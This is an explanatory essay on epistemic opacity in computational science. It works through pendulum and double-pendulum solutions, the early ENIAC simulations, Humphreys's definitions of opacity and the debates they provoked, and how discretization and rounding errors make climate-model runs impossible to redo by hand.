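# Epistemic opacity in computational science: why some computed results cannot be followed by human reasoning, and what that means for understanding

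## Analytic solutions, numerical solutions and understanding

In the philosophy of science, a computation is epistemically opaque if its users cannot fully follow it. In the standard version of the idea, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys worked out for computer simulations, a process is opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that matter to justifying its result. Weather forecasts, some mathematical proofs and the answers of neural networks come from such processes. The idea rests on a contrast between solving a mathematical model analytically and solving it numerically, which a pendulum can illustrate.

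### Two ways of getting a result from a model

A mathematical model is a set of equations or rules that represents some part of the world. Building one means choosing what to leave out. The usual model of a pendulum ignores air resistance, the stretch of the string and the size of the bob (the weight at the end). It keeps the string's length L, the bob's mass m and the strength of gravity g. Someone still has to work out what follows from the model, such as how long one full swing takes.

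For small swings a student can do this on paper. The derivation in UCF Pressbooks' *The Simple Pendulum*, a textbook chapter, starts from the force that pulls the bob back towards its lowest point, which is mg sin θ, where θ is the angle between the string and the vertical. Below about 15 degrees, sin θ differs from θ itself (in radians) by roughly 1 per cent or less, so the force is very nearly mgθ. The bob's distance along its arc is s = Lθ, which turns the force into (mg/L)s: twice as far out, twice the pull. Anything that obeys a rule of this kind, with a force of k times the distance, swings back and forth with a period of 2π√(m/k). Put mg/L in place of k and the mass cancels:

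T = 2π√(L/g)

This is an analytic solution, a formula derived by mathematical reasoning that gives the model's result for all values of its parameters. It gives a period of 2.01 seconds for a one-metre pendulum, but it is more useful for showing what the period depends on. There is no m on the right-hand side, so a heavy bob and a light one have the same period. L is under a square root, so a string four times as long doubles the period. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, a pendulum clock would run slow by a factor of 2.45. The formula can also be solved for g, and the chapter uses a length of 75 centimetres and a period of 1.7357 seconds to calculate that g is 9.8281 metres per second squared. The derivation is short enough for a reader to find where the mass drops out, which happens because gravity pulls harder on a heavier bob in exactly the proportion in which the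 bob is harder to move.

The other way is a numerical solution, an approximate result computed step by step for particular values. Take a one-metre string and a one-kilogram bob, and let go at 10 degrees. The model fixes the bob's acceleration at that instant. Assume that the acceleration holds for a hundredth of a second, work out the new speed and the new angle, and repeat until the bob comes back. About two hundred rounds of arithmetic yield a period close to 2.01 seconds, for that one pendulum. Somebody who wanted to know whether mass matters would have to run the whole thing again with a two-kilogram bob, then with a five-kilogram one, and notice that the answer stayed put. After enough runs this person could be confident that mass makes no difference, and would still have no idea why. (Unless they went back to the equation and saw the mass cancel, which is to say, did some of the analytic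 work after all.)

### The double pendulum

A simple formula gives the period of an ordinary pendulum's small swings, with no need for a computer. When the same pendulum is released from 90 degrees, its true period is about 18 per cent longer than this. An exact solution for wide swings exists, but it requires the less familiar Jacobi elliptic functions. Analytic solutions are rarer than school physics suggests, and Szumiński and Kapitaniak (2026) conclude in *Dynamics and non-integrability of the variable-length double pendulum* that finding an explicit solution to a set of differential equations "is something special".

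Now hang a second pendulum from the bob of the first. Describing this double pendulum takes two angles, θ₁ and θ₂, and the speeds at which they change, ω₁ and ω₂. With every mass and length set to 1, the simplification that Salnikov (2013), in *Integrability of the double pendulum*, adopts, the angular accelerations a₁ and a₂ obey two equations:

2a₁ + a₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + ω₂² sin(θ₁ − θ₂) + 2g sin θ₁ = 0

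a₂ + a₁ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − ω₁² sin(θ₁ − θ₂) + g sin θ₂ = 0

Deriving the equations of motion for a double pendulum is a standard exercise in mechanics courses. But each arm's acceleration depends on what the other arm is doing at that moment, and no one has found a general formula that turns the starting angles and speeds into the angles at a later time. *Chaos and Regularity in the Double Pendulum with Lagrangian Descriptors* (Jiménez López and García-Garrido, 2024) describes motions that range from periodic to chaotic. In a chaotic motion, a tiny difference between two starting positions grows roughly exponentially until the two motions no longer resemble each other, so a simulation run from one position is a poor guide to the motion from even nearby positions.

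Whether the formula is impossible or merely missing is a subtler matter. Without gravity the double pendulum is what mathematicians call integrable: its energy and its angular momentum both stay constant, and two constants are enough to make the motion tractable. Gravity spoils the second one. Salnikov used a computer to argue that nothing suitable takes its place, with enough control over the precision, in Salnikov's view, to count as more than numerical evidence. Szumiński and Kapitaniak, in a version of their paper dated February 2026, nevertheless describe a proof of non-integrability as still missing. The established method needs one explicit, non-trivial solution to start from, and for the classical double pendulum nobody has one. (They do prove the result for a variant whose upper arm changes length.)

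In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, the philosophers Frigg and Reiss discuss a close relative of this system, a pendulum with a hinged arm. They imagine that next year a mathematician introduces a new class of functions, one of which solves it. That would be an important advance in mathematics, but the model would represent the same thing as before. So "no analytic solution" often means no solution in terms of the functions that people currently know how to handle, which depends partly on what people know.

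In the meantime, a computer has to step through the motion separately for each starting position. Jiménez López and García-Garrido did this for large collections of starting positions and found that, for a given ratio of the masses, chaotic motions take up the largest share when the two pendulums are equally long. Researchers can therefore reach general conclusions numerically, but they do so by finding patterns across many outputs, much as the person with three bobs would learn that mass makes no difference. They have no derivation in which to look for the reason behind the pattern. Frigg and Reiss count this among the drawbacks of numerical results, which lose generality and are in many ways "less revealing" than analytic ones.

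### Simulation and the first electronic computers

Computing the double pendulum's motion step by step is a small example of a simulation, a computation that traces how a modelled system behaves, usually over time. Humphreys originally defined computer simulation as a way to explore mathematical models on a computer where analytic methods are not available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out that people also simulate when analytic methods are available. A simulation does not need to start from the equations of a physical theory. In agent-based modelling, which is common in the social sciences, researchers give rules to many individual agents and observe what they produce together.

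Step-by-step calculation is much older than electronics. NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* recounts how the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson imagined 64,000 human "computers", people who calculate for a living, working out the weather together. During the Second World War, women with desk calculators produced artillery firing tables for the US Army. According to Metropolis's memoir *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (1987), seeing this work inspired the physicist John Mauchly to propose an electronic machine for the job. Mauchly reasoned that circuits that could count could also do arithmetic, and could therefore solve difference equations, which replace continuous change with small finite steps. The result was ENIAC, completed in 1945. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, records that the machine's first real problem, which it worked on from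 late 1945 into early 1946, was a greatly simplified model of how a fusion bomb ignites.

The second technique of that decade uses chance. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness. Eckhardt (1987), in *Stan Ulam, John von Neumann, and the Monte Carlo Method*, reprints Ulam's own account. Ulam spent a lot of time trying to calculate the probability of winning the solitaire game Canfield from the possible arrangements of the cards. He then wondered whether it might be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the wins, and immediately thought of applying the same idea to neutrons.

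Physicists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, had the same difficulty with a bomb that Ulam had with the cards. They could fairly easily work out the odds for a single neutron over the next tiny fraction of a second: it might split a nucleus, bounce off one, get stuck or leave the weapon altogether. But these events could follow one another in too many ways for the physicists to work through. Some systems of this sort can be described as a whole by an equation. Haigh and colleagues give the example of Einstein's equations for Brownian motion, which describe the expected spread of a gas cloud without following its molecules. Nobody could find a manageable equation for the exploding core.

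In March 1947, John von Neumann, the mathematician who took up Ulam's idea, set out a plan in which each punched card would hold the state of one neutron at one moment. ENIAC would read the card, use random numbers to decide how far the neutron travelled and what happened when it hit something, and punch new cards for the outcome, including up to four new neutrons if a nucleus split. The operators would then feed the new cards back in. ENIAC ran a more ambitious version in April and May 1948, the first Monte Carlo simulation on a computer. ENIAC made the sampling faster, but the idea was not new. Metropolis reports that Enrico Fermi had used it on neutrons in Rome in the early 1930s, with little more than a small mechanical adding machine, and never published it.

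ENIAC was used to solve difference equations again in 1950, for the first computer weather forecasts, which Lynch (2008) later recreated in *The ENIAC Forecasts*. The forecasts were based on a simple equation, in which the spin of a parcel of air, including the spin it gets from the Earth's rotation, stays constant as the parcel moves. The meteorologists applied the equation to a grid of 19 by 16 points over North America and the surrounding oceans. They worked for 33 days and nights, punched about 100,000 cards and produced four forecasts, each of which took about 24 hours to compute and covered 24 hours of weather. Most meteorologists had thought the equation too idealised for practical use, and its success surprised them.

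### Trusting a result and understanding it

Ulam's card game also shows that an estimate can become more trustworthy without becoming better understood. Suppose a player lays out 100 games and wins 30. The chance of winning is then probably between 21 and 39 per cent. If the player wins 3,000 of 10,000 games, the margin of error falls to less than one percentage point either way, and a computer can shrink it further by dealing more games. The player then has very strong grounds for believing the figure. But the player still cannot say why it is near 30 rather than 10 or 60. The only way to find out how a small change in the rules would affect it is to deal again under the new rules.

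Trusting a result, in this sense, means having good grounds for thinking it correct. Understanding why it holds means grasping how it depends on what produced it, well enough to say what would change it. The pendulum formula provides this understanding for length, mass and gravity. It is also possible to understand where a result comes from without having good grounds to trust it. A student who applies the formula to a swing of 90 degrees understands where the answer comes from, but the answer is wrong. A stepwise computation that keeps sin θ instead of approximating it as θ gives the right answer if the steps are small enough.

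Much of the practical work on numerical methods is about making sure that results can be trusted. Szumiński and Kapitaniak, for example, check their computed motions by tracking the total energy, which should never change. If it drifts, something has gone wrong in the arithmetic. Passing this check is a reason to believe the run, but it does not explain why the lower arm flips over in one run and not in another that started almost identically.

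For a weather forecast, a correct answer is close to all that anybody needs, at least on the day. It is less clearly enough when people want to apply a model to new circumstances. Frigg and Reiss note that a computed result can match the data because an error in the calculation happens to cancel a faulty assumption in the model, and a modeller who does not know why the result matched has less reason to rely on the model elsewhere. Sometimes there is little data to match against. When the weapons designers turned to fusion after the war, they had no controlled fusion reaction to study in the laboratory, and the historian Peter Galison describes their simulations as an artificial world in which they ran "experiments" instead.

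Philosophers disagree about how much of this is new. Frigg and Reiss think that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems, and that the difficulties peculiar to them are mostly mathematical or psychological. Humphreys thinks the change goes deeper. Durán (2019) summarises his view in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, writing that computers extend what people can find out but move people away from the centre of the production of knowledge. In 1950 this displacement was still modest. Von Neumann estimated that the ENIAC forecasts would have taken five years to calculate by hand, which is far too long for a day's weather but within one person's working life. Many later computations would take far longer than a working life. If no person can follow the route from the model to the result, but there are good grounds for believing the result, what, if anything, has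 been lost?

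## Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity

Whether anything has been lost depends on what it means for a person to be unable to follow a computation. Humphreys gave one account in a 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, and a more careful one in a 2009 paper. Most later writers start from the 2009 version, including some who criticize it.

The 2004 statement concerns only simulations. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, quotes Humphreys as calling the path from a simulation's initial state to its final state opaque because most of the steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". The philosopher Hajo Greif quotes a passage from the same 2004 book in which Humphreys treats transparency as the ability to break down what happens between a model's inputs and outputs "into modular steps". The derivation of the pendulum formula easily passes this test, because each line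 follows from the one before and a reader can check any of them.

### Weak and essential opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, extends the idea from simulations to processes of every kind and distinguishes two strengths of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls the first kind "weak" opacity. Every essentially opaque process is also weakly opaque, but many weakly opaque processes become transparent once someone studies them.

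The stepwise calculation of a pendulum's period takes about two hundred rounds of arithmetic. It is weakly opaque to a person who has seen only the answer, but that person could remove the opacity by redoing every round with a calculator over a day or two. Nobody could do this for a modern climate simulation. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people in this way.

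Both definitions are relative to an agent, which can seem odd. When Schliesser (2026) applied the idea to language models in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, one reader asked in the comments whether cars, televisions and refrigerators were opaque too, since the reader did not know how any of them worked. Under the weak definition they are opaque to that reader, but they are not essentially opaque, because the reader could learn how they work. Another reader answered that what matters is whether the relevant experts can trace a failure to its cause, not whether a particular person understands the system. Philosophers who call simulations opaque without saying to whom usually mean something closer to this. Beisbart suggests they mean opaque to human beings in general, or to a scientist of average ability.

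The time t matters only for weak opacity, because an agent's knowledge can grow over time but its nature, San Pedro assumes, stays the same.

The phrase "could never know" is harder to define, and Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, consider several readings. If it means logical impossibility, hardly anything is essentially opaque, since a person could add up a trillion numbers without contradiction. If it means impossibility for a being with a human essence, someone has to specify that essence, and philosophers have argued about essences since Aristotle. If it means physical impossibility, what counts as opaque depends on which physical theory one adopts. Durán and Formanek settle for the common-sense view that people act in finite time and space, with finite minds. This fits Humphreys's remark that no human or group of humans can "in practice" reproduce or understand most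 of these computations.

On this reading, essential opacity has no sharp boundary. Working out the ENIAC weather forecasts by hand would have been unreasonable but possible. The definition doesn't settle whether a computation that needs fifty years of hand arithmetic, or a team of a thousand people, is essentially opaque. This vagueness matters little in most real cases, because large simulations are far beyond any plausible boundary.

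The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is harder to interpret, and Humphreys explains it mainly by example. One mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to include. Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it to know that its display is accurate. Humphreys adds only that relevance depends on the kind of process.

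### The anthropocentric predicament

Humphreys introduced the definitions to support a larger claim about the place of people in science. The theory of knowledge has nearly always been about human knowledge, as Humphreys illustrates with titles such as Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* and Berkeley's *Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*. But Humphreys argues that in a growing number of fields there are now better authorities than people. This raises the question of how people can understand and evaluate computational methods that go beyond their own abilities, which Humphreys calls the anthropocentric predicament.

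Philosophers had already worried that people can see the world only from a human point of view. In that older problem, the theories and other representations people used to understand the world were made to fit human minds. A simulation also has to suit the computer. Its designers may simplify a model because the full version would take too long to run, or build on old code that nobody wants to rewrite, and a research team may have to leave much to its programmers.

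Humphreys distinguishes two scenarios. In the hybrid scenario, machines do at least part of the science and people deal with the results, so the limits of human thinking still matter. In the automated scenario, machines do all of it and those limits no longer matter. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting philosophically, but expected the hybrid one to last for the near term and limited the 2009 paper to it. Opacity to humans is a problem mainly in the hybrid scenario, because a person has to interpret the output. In a fully automated science, the agent X would be a machine, and a computation opaque to every human might be transparent to X.

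### The dispute with Frigg and Reiss

The 2009 paper is a reply to Frigg and Reiss, who had collected four claims about simulation from the philosophical literature and found each either wrong or not new. The claims are that simulations create a parallel world for experiments, require a new theory of knowledge, require a new account of how models relate to real things, and form an activity of their own between theory and experiment. Frigg and Reiss reply mostly by pointing to the same features outside simulation. People who run simulations study one system to learn about another, but so do medical researchers who test a drug on a small group of patients and engineers who put a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel. Simulation models contain fudge factors, but so do models that physicists work through with pencil and paper.

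Humphreys readily gives up the claim about parallel worlds and treats the phrase about lying between theory and experiment as a metaphor. The remaining disagreement is about knowledge and how models apply to the world.

Frigg and Reiss imagine a mathematician whose new functions solve the hinged pendulum's equation without changing what the model represents. Humphreys replies that the new solution would still change something, by making the steps from the model to its application transparent. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Frigg and Reiss are concerned with what the equation's symbols stand for, which does stay the same, while Humphreys is concerned with how a person gets from the equation to a prediction and whether that person can check the steps. Frigg and Reiss could still call this a mathematical difference and not a philosophical one. Humphreys answers that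 mathematics has often had philosophical consequences, as when mathematicians found consistent non-Euclidean geometries.

The other part concerns what is possible in principle. Frigg and Reiss at one point imagine a future computer that calculates every state of a system "in no time at all". Another sceptic, Stöckler, writes that in principle people could work out anything in a simulation without a computer. Humphreys calls this kind of remark "a philosophical fantasy". A prediction has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that took a million years to run would predict nothing, even if the right forecast followed from it logically. Some early simulations really were small enough to do by hand, including the first versions of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, but almost all current ones go far beyond that. (The sentence in which Humphreys sums up the point came out garbled: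 "just as humans cannot in principle see atoms, neither can humans in principle". Durán and Formanek suspect that one "in principle" should be "in practice".)

Humphreys seems right that scientists' practical limits matter to what they know. But this weakens the claim that opacity is new. If opacity depends on what people can manage in practice, then any undertaking too big for one person to oversee could be opaque, and there were plenty of those before 1945.

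### Opacity before computers

Schliesser, who has pursued this thought in several blog posts in 2026, paraphrases opacity as a decision-maker's inability to survey, in good time, the steps that lead from a known input to a known and desirable output. This version adds a deadline and a responsible person to Humphreys's definition. It also makes opacity largely a matter of cost, because watching every step may be possible but not worth the expense. Schliesser's version is broad enough that people are often opaque to one another, as Schliesser notes in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*.

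In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser draws historical examples from the division of labour. He quotes Adam Smith's remark in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the number of people who help to supply an ordinary labourer with possessions "exceeds all computation". No one can survey that process. In Smith's pin factory, by contrast, part of the work happens under one roof, where somebody can watch it. Dispersed work can also be surveyable, as it was when Gaspard de Prony organised the production of mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each human computer did a small piece of arithmetic without needing to understand the rest, but the mathematician in charge could in principle check every step. Charles Babbage modelled a calculating engine on this arrangement. Schliesser thinks this may explain why opacity was not a central concern in the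 early history of computing, since a well-trained mathematician could in principle follow the whole machine.

Another post, *On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining*, draws on Rousseau's *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755). The ruler of a large country cannot watch everyone in it and so appoints officials, but then cannot see what the officials are doing. Schliesser adds that the inspectors, censuses and registers governments introduce to deal with this create further opacity.

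How new Humphreys's opacity is depends partly on how it differs from the opacity of a bureaucracy. D. S. Battistoli, a commenter on Schliesser's blog, points out that a ruler can send an auditor afterwards to find out why the bureaucracy did what it did. Humphreys also insists that opacity in computational science has very different sources from the opacity of divided scientific labour, in which no one person understands all of a project. He does not explain the difference there, but Battistoli's example suggests one. Some official took each step in the bureaucracy and knew about it at the time, so an auditor can ask, but nobody ever knew the billions of steps in a long simulation.

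Humphreys dates the change to the 1940s, when it first became possible to automate the route from theory to application in a way that made parts of it "completely inaccessible to humans". That is too strong, at least for an ordinary simulation, because a programmer can often run it again, stop it at a chosen step and read off the exact numbers. An auditor can't expect the same from officials, who may forget things or lie. But nobody can check every step of the simulation, so the change is in how many steps no person has ever looked at, which may be enough to justify a separate name. Schliesser suspects that language models are harder to audit than this, since even their engineers may not be able to survey the steps afterwards, but thinks they intensify an old problem of government rather than create a new kind.

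### Steps of a justification

Durán and Formanek try to make the definition more exact by specifying the "epistemically relevant elements" of a process. They reason that a process with such elements must work as a justification, an argument that leads from premises to a conclusion, and not just as a series of physical events in a machine. In a simulation, the premises are the model's assumptions and starting conditions, the conclusion is the output, and the relevant elements are the steps in between.

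Knowing these steps requires access to them and the ability to survey them. A person lacks access if the computer produces and discards intermediate values too fast for anyone to keep up. A person with full access may still find that there are too many steps to check. A justification is surveyable, in a sense borrowed from work on mathematical proof, if a person can check it step by step in a reasonable time. The two can come apart, as the ENIAC forecasts illustrate. A sceptical meteorologist could have pulled out any of the 100,000 punched cards and read it, but would hardly have had time to check them all. (The definition that Durán and Formanek finally give joins the two failures with "and". Taken literally, it would excuse a process whose every step sits in a log that nobody could finish reading. Their discussion suggests that either failure is enough.)

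Their example of a transparent computation is a program that displays the words "hello world". Someone who writes it directly in machine code and understands the computer's basic circuits can justify every step. This person already knows how a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, works, and so may take its result as justified without tracing its workings each time it operates.

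This reading makes opacity a problem of trust. If people must survey the steps behind a result to be justified in believing it, they are not justified in believing the results of most simulations. Durán and Formanek compare this to a difficulty in mathematics, where nobody can inspect every natural number, yet mathematicians prove statements about all of them using methods such as induction, which themselves need justification. For simulations, Durán and Formanek propose computational reliabilism, the view that belief in a result is justified if the process behind it reliably gives trustworthy results.

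Julian Newman thinks that no such remedy is necessary, because opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering. In his view, the modular structure of well-designed software lets people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good design also creates some opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one level from those who work on the next.

Beisbart raises a different objection, that on Durán and Formanek's reading, calling a simulation opaque means only that nobody can verify it by hand, where verifying means checking that the program solves the model's equations correctly. Modellers have known this for a long time, which is why they test their programs on problems with known solutions. Beisbart also thinks that a definition of opacity should cover difficulties in understanding a result as well as in checking it, and proposes one that does.

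### Degrees of opacity, and opacity without a limited agent

Under Humphreys's wording, a single unknown element makes a process opaque, so someone who has checked 199 of the pendulum's 200 rounds is in the same position as someone who has checked none. Humphreys mentions in a footnote that readers can define partial and full opacity for themselves, and San Pedro argues that they should. It is natural to say that opacity varies with how much of a process a person knows, which can differ between people and change over time, and with how hard the process is for that person to follow. Essential opacity then sets a level below which a given agent cannot reduce the opacity of a process. San Pedro does not offer a way to measure these degrees.

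San Pedro's test case is again the pendulum. San Pedro treats the numerical solution for swings of any size as an opaque simulation. For small swings, the usual approximation of sin θ as θ leads to a simple solution that anyone with standard mathematics can follow:

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

where θ₀ is the angle of release. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce opacity, sometimes to nothing, and that computer simulations are therefore not opaque by necessity. An obvious objection is that a formula is no longer a simulation. San Pedro answers that simulation in a broad sense includes choosing and simplifying the model, and that both methods end in a table of numbers anyway. San Pedro takes another worry more seriously, which is that the expert knowledge may itself be opaque, so that the opacity has only moved.

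The example is less persuasive than the idea of degrees. The approximation changes the problem, so solving for a narrow swing does not make the computation for a wide swing any easier to follow. A simpler argument also leads to San Pedro's conclusion. The two hundred rounds of arithmetic are a simulation, and a patient person can check all of them, so not every simulation is essentially opaque. Humphreys can accept this because he usually writes about "most" simulations.

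Unlike San Pedro, whose account centres on the agent, Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that agents' limits cannot explain all opacity. Other authors trace opacity to a lack of technical skill, a failure to follow good practice or, like Humphreys, the nature of the agent. Alvarado, who had earlier worked with Humphreys on representations that are opaque to people, holds that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from any agent's limits nor changes with them. Alvarado calls such cases agent-neutral or agent-independent.

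Software testing may be an example. Durán and Formanek cite John Symons and Jack Horner for the point that nobody could test every possible path through a piece of software on a human timescale. A program with 300 independent yes-or-no branches has 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Even an agent that worked a billion times faster than a human could test only a tiny fraction of them.

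Humphreys's definition still gives the right result here, since any realistic X would fail to know all the elements. But if Alvarado is right, it gives the wrong reason, because it attributes the opacity to the nature of X when the cause lies in the program. In *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, Boge and Grünke make a similar distinction between contingent opacity and a fundamental kind, which, as Beisbart notes, they define over agents in general. The distinction has some practical use, since training, better tools or a larger team may help with opacity that comes from an agent's limits, while opacity that comes from the process itself would require changing the process.

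### Which steps are relevant?

None of this settles what an epistemically relevant element is. Beisbart complains that even "knows" is unclear in Humphreys's definition. Knowing an element of a computation might mean knowing that it exists, what it is for, what its inputs and outputs were, or whether it was correct. For example, somebody who has read the pendulum program knows the rule applied in round 150, but not what the angle was.

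Beisbart then raises a dilemma about the elements. The example is HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, which in one application gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. If the elements are large, such as the state of the model at a particular date, they are clearly relevant, but scientists can know them because they appear in the output they study, so the simulation counts as transparent. If the elements are small, such as single additions, nobody can know all of them, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, and if they are not relevant, the simulation again counts as transparent.

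The suspicion that single additions do not matter has some support. Scientists rely on instruments without knowing much about how they work inside, and Alvarado, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has since argued that a simulation is itself an instrument, which its makers refine and calibrate like any other. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that following every molecule in a glass of water by computer would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise the turbulence or the temperature. Making relevance depend on what the agent wants to know does not help, because, as Beisbart points out, a process would then become transparent to anyone who took no interest in it.

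Beisbart acknowledges that Durán and Formanek's repair offers a solution. If knowing a step means checking that it is correct, it no longer matters how one divides up the computation, because the steps will be either too large or too numerous to check by hand. Single additions also become relevant again, because a mistake in one of them can spoil the result. When the double pendulum's motion is chaotic, even a very small mistake can do so.

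The half-adder reopens the problem, however. If a person who knows how a circuit works may skip its operations, then the same might hold for the whole chip, for a standard routine that solves equations, and eventually for the entire program, which leaves only a few large, well-known steps. A reasonable limit is to let the person skip only the parts they know the workings of. Someone who knows only that a part has worked well before is trusting the computation from that point on rather than following it.

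The solution also works only for questions of trust. Someone who wants to understand why the sea rises by 0.44 metres, rather than 0.2 or 0.8, would gain very little from a certified list of every addition. Humphreys had already acknowledged in 2004 that leaving out detail can increase understanding. This person needs to know how the figure would change under, for example, a different assumption about clouds or a different starting state of the ocean.

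## How a numerical solution is computed and why it cannot be redone by hand

The program that calculated the 0.44-metre rise in sea level works on the same principle as the stepwise pendulum calculation. Each step is understandable, but a person could not redo the run, mainly because it has too many steps. Small errors also enter at every step, and some systems magnify them.

### From an equation to a number

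The pendulum's equation describes continuous motion, giving the bob's angular acceleration as −(g/L) sin θ at every instant. No computer can work through every instant, so the first task is discretization, which replaces the continuous equation with one that proceeds in finite steps. For the pendulum, only time needs to be divided, but climate modellers also divide the air and the ocean into cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that after this step nobody is technically solving the original equations. The output only approximates their solution.

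The next choice is an algorithm, an exact recipe for getting from one step to the next. The simplest is Euler's method, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. For a step of h seconds and an angular speed ω, it consists of two lines:

new θ = θ + hω

new ω = ω − h(g/L) sin θ

A programmer turns the algorithm into code, a compiler translates the code into instructions for a particular kind of machine, and the machine carries them out on numbers of limited length. Humphreys considers this process part of what is new about simulation, because a physical device now reaches predictions through a series of discrete operations, whereas theorists used to deduce them from a theory. Humphreys adds that code is a simulation only while it is running.

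### Two steps of Euler's method

A one-metre pendulum starts at rest at an angle of 10 degrees, or 0.174533 radians, with g equal to 9.81 metres per second squared and a time step h of 0.01 seconds. The sine of the angle is 0.173648, so the initial angular acceleration is −1.7035 radians per second squared. In the first step, the pendulum is not yet moving, so the angle stays the same and the angular velocity becomes 0.01 × −1.7035, or −0.017035 radians per second. In the second step, this velocity changes the angle by −0.000170 radians, and the angular velocity doubles.

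| Time (s) | Angle by Euler's method | Speed by Euler's method | True angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.174533 | 0 | 0.174533 |
| 0.01 | 0.174533 | −0.017035 | 0.174448 |
| 0.02 | 0.174363 | −0.034070 | 0.174192 |

By then the true pendulum has moved twice as far. Euler's method kept the bob still for the first hundredth of a second, while the real one was already speeding up. This is truncation error, which comes from using finite steps. The exact change in angle over one step is an infinite sum that begins hω + ½h²a, where a is the angular acceleration, and Euler's method cuts it off after the first term.

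The gap after two steps is about a hundredth of a degree, but such gaps add up. After one full swing the calculated bob comes back to about 11 degrees, which is higher than it started, and a real pendulum never does this. Steps of a thousandth of a second reduce the figure to 10.1 degrees but take ten times as much computation. Another fix needs less computation: calculate the new speed first, then use it instead of the old speed to update the angle. The swing then stops growing, even though the model and the step size haven't changed.

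Rounding error comes instead from keeping only a limited number of digits. Ten degrees is π/18 radians, a number whose decimals never end, so 0.174533 was slightly wrong before the calculation began. Computers usually keep about 16 significant digits and drop the rest after each operation. Somebody who kept only three decimals would start from 0.175, subtract 0.00017, round back to 0.175 and find that the bob had not moved after two steps. Smaller steps reduce the truncation error, but they also need more operations, each with its own rounding, so they help only up to a point.

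Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total is then 1.01. Compilers may rearrange sums to save time, so the same code can yield different digits on different machines. Valdes, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *The BRIDGE HadCM3 family of climate models*, describe the versions of HadCM3 that their group at the University of Bristol uses. Two of the routines are faster than the originals and scientifically identical to them, but not "bit reproducible", which means that the output does not match digit for digit. (Software faults can do much more damage. Without one particular fix, some compilers produce a global air temperature that is off by about 0.75 °C.)

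### Counting the steps of a climate run

The climate model HadCM3 divides the atmosphere into a grid of 96 by 73 points with 19 levels, or 133,152 cells. At the equator, each cell is more than 400 kilometres wide from west to east. The program advances in 30-minute steps, which makes 48 steps a day and 17,280 in the model's 360-day year. Simulating 400 years takes about 6.9 million steps and about 9.2 × 10¹¹ cell updates. A person doing one update a second without stopping would need about 29,000 years.

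One a second is a very generous rate, because updating the atmosphere includes calculating how radiation passes through the air in six short-wave and eight long-wave bands. Clouds are far smaller than a cell, so the program also has to estimate cloud cover from the moisture in the whole cell. The count also leaves out the ocean, which has about six times as many cells according to BRIDGE's *HadCM3 Workflow*, a set of notes from the Bristol group. The scientific part of the code alone is about 500,000 lines of Fortran. The model simulates 100 years a day on 28 processor cores, so the 400-year run takes four days. The group's typical run covers 5,000 simulated years, because the deep ocean needs thousands of years to settle.

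Working day and night, the 64,000 human computers in Richardson's imagined weather office could do 9.2 × 10¹¹ updates in under six months if each person did one update a second. An hour per update is probably closer to the truth, and at that rate they would need more than 1,600 years. HadCM3 is also a small model. Valdes and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it ran more than a thousand times faster than some of the Met Office's newer models.

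Beisbart uses the philosopher Cyrille Imbert's term "global opacity" for this situation, in which the whole is opaque even though each computation may be transparent.

### Long calculations and sensitive ones

The length of a calculation and its sensitivity to small errors are separate problems, although a climate model has both. Simulating an ordinary pendulum for about 290 years in steps of a hundredth of a second takes as many steps as the climate run has cell updates, too many for anyone to check. But the pendulum is not sensitive to small errors. If two frictionless pendulums started a ten-billionth of a radian apart, they would still be less than a degree apart after 290 years.

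The logistic map, which turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x), has the opposite combination. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943. A patient person could do 33 steps by hand in an afternoon. But if a second person starts from 0.3000000001, the two lists agree closely at first and no longer resemble each other after about 33 steps.

The reason is visible in an exact formula. Write x as sin²φ, for some angle φ. Then 4x(1 − x) is 4 sin²φ cos²φ, which equals sin²(2φ). Each step simply doubles the angle, so after n steps

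xₙ = sin²(2ⁿφ)

Any difference between two starting angles also doubles at each step. A difference of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about a tenth of a radian in 30 steps and to nearly one radian in 33. Rounding has the same effect as slightly changing the starting angle, so a sequence computed with 16 digits no longer follows the true one after roughly 50 steps.

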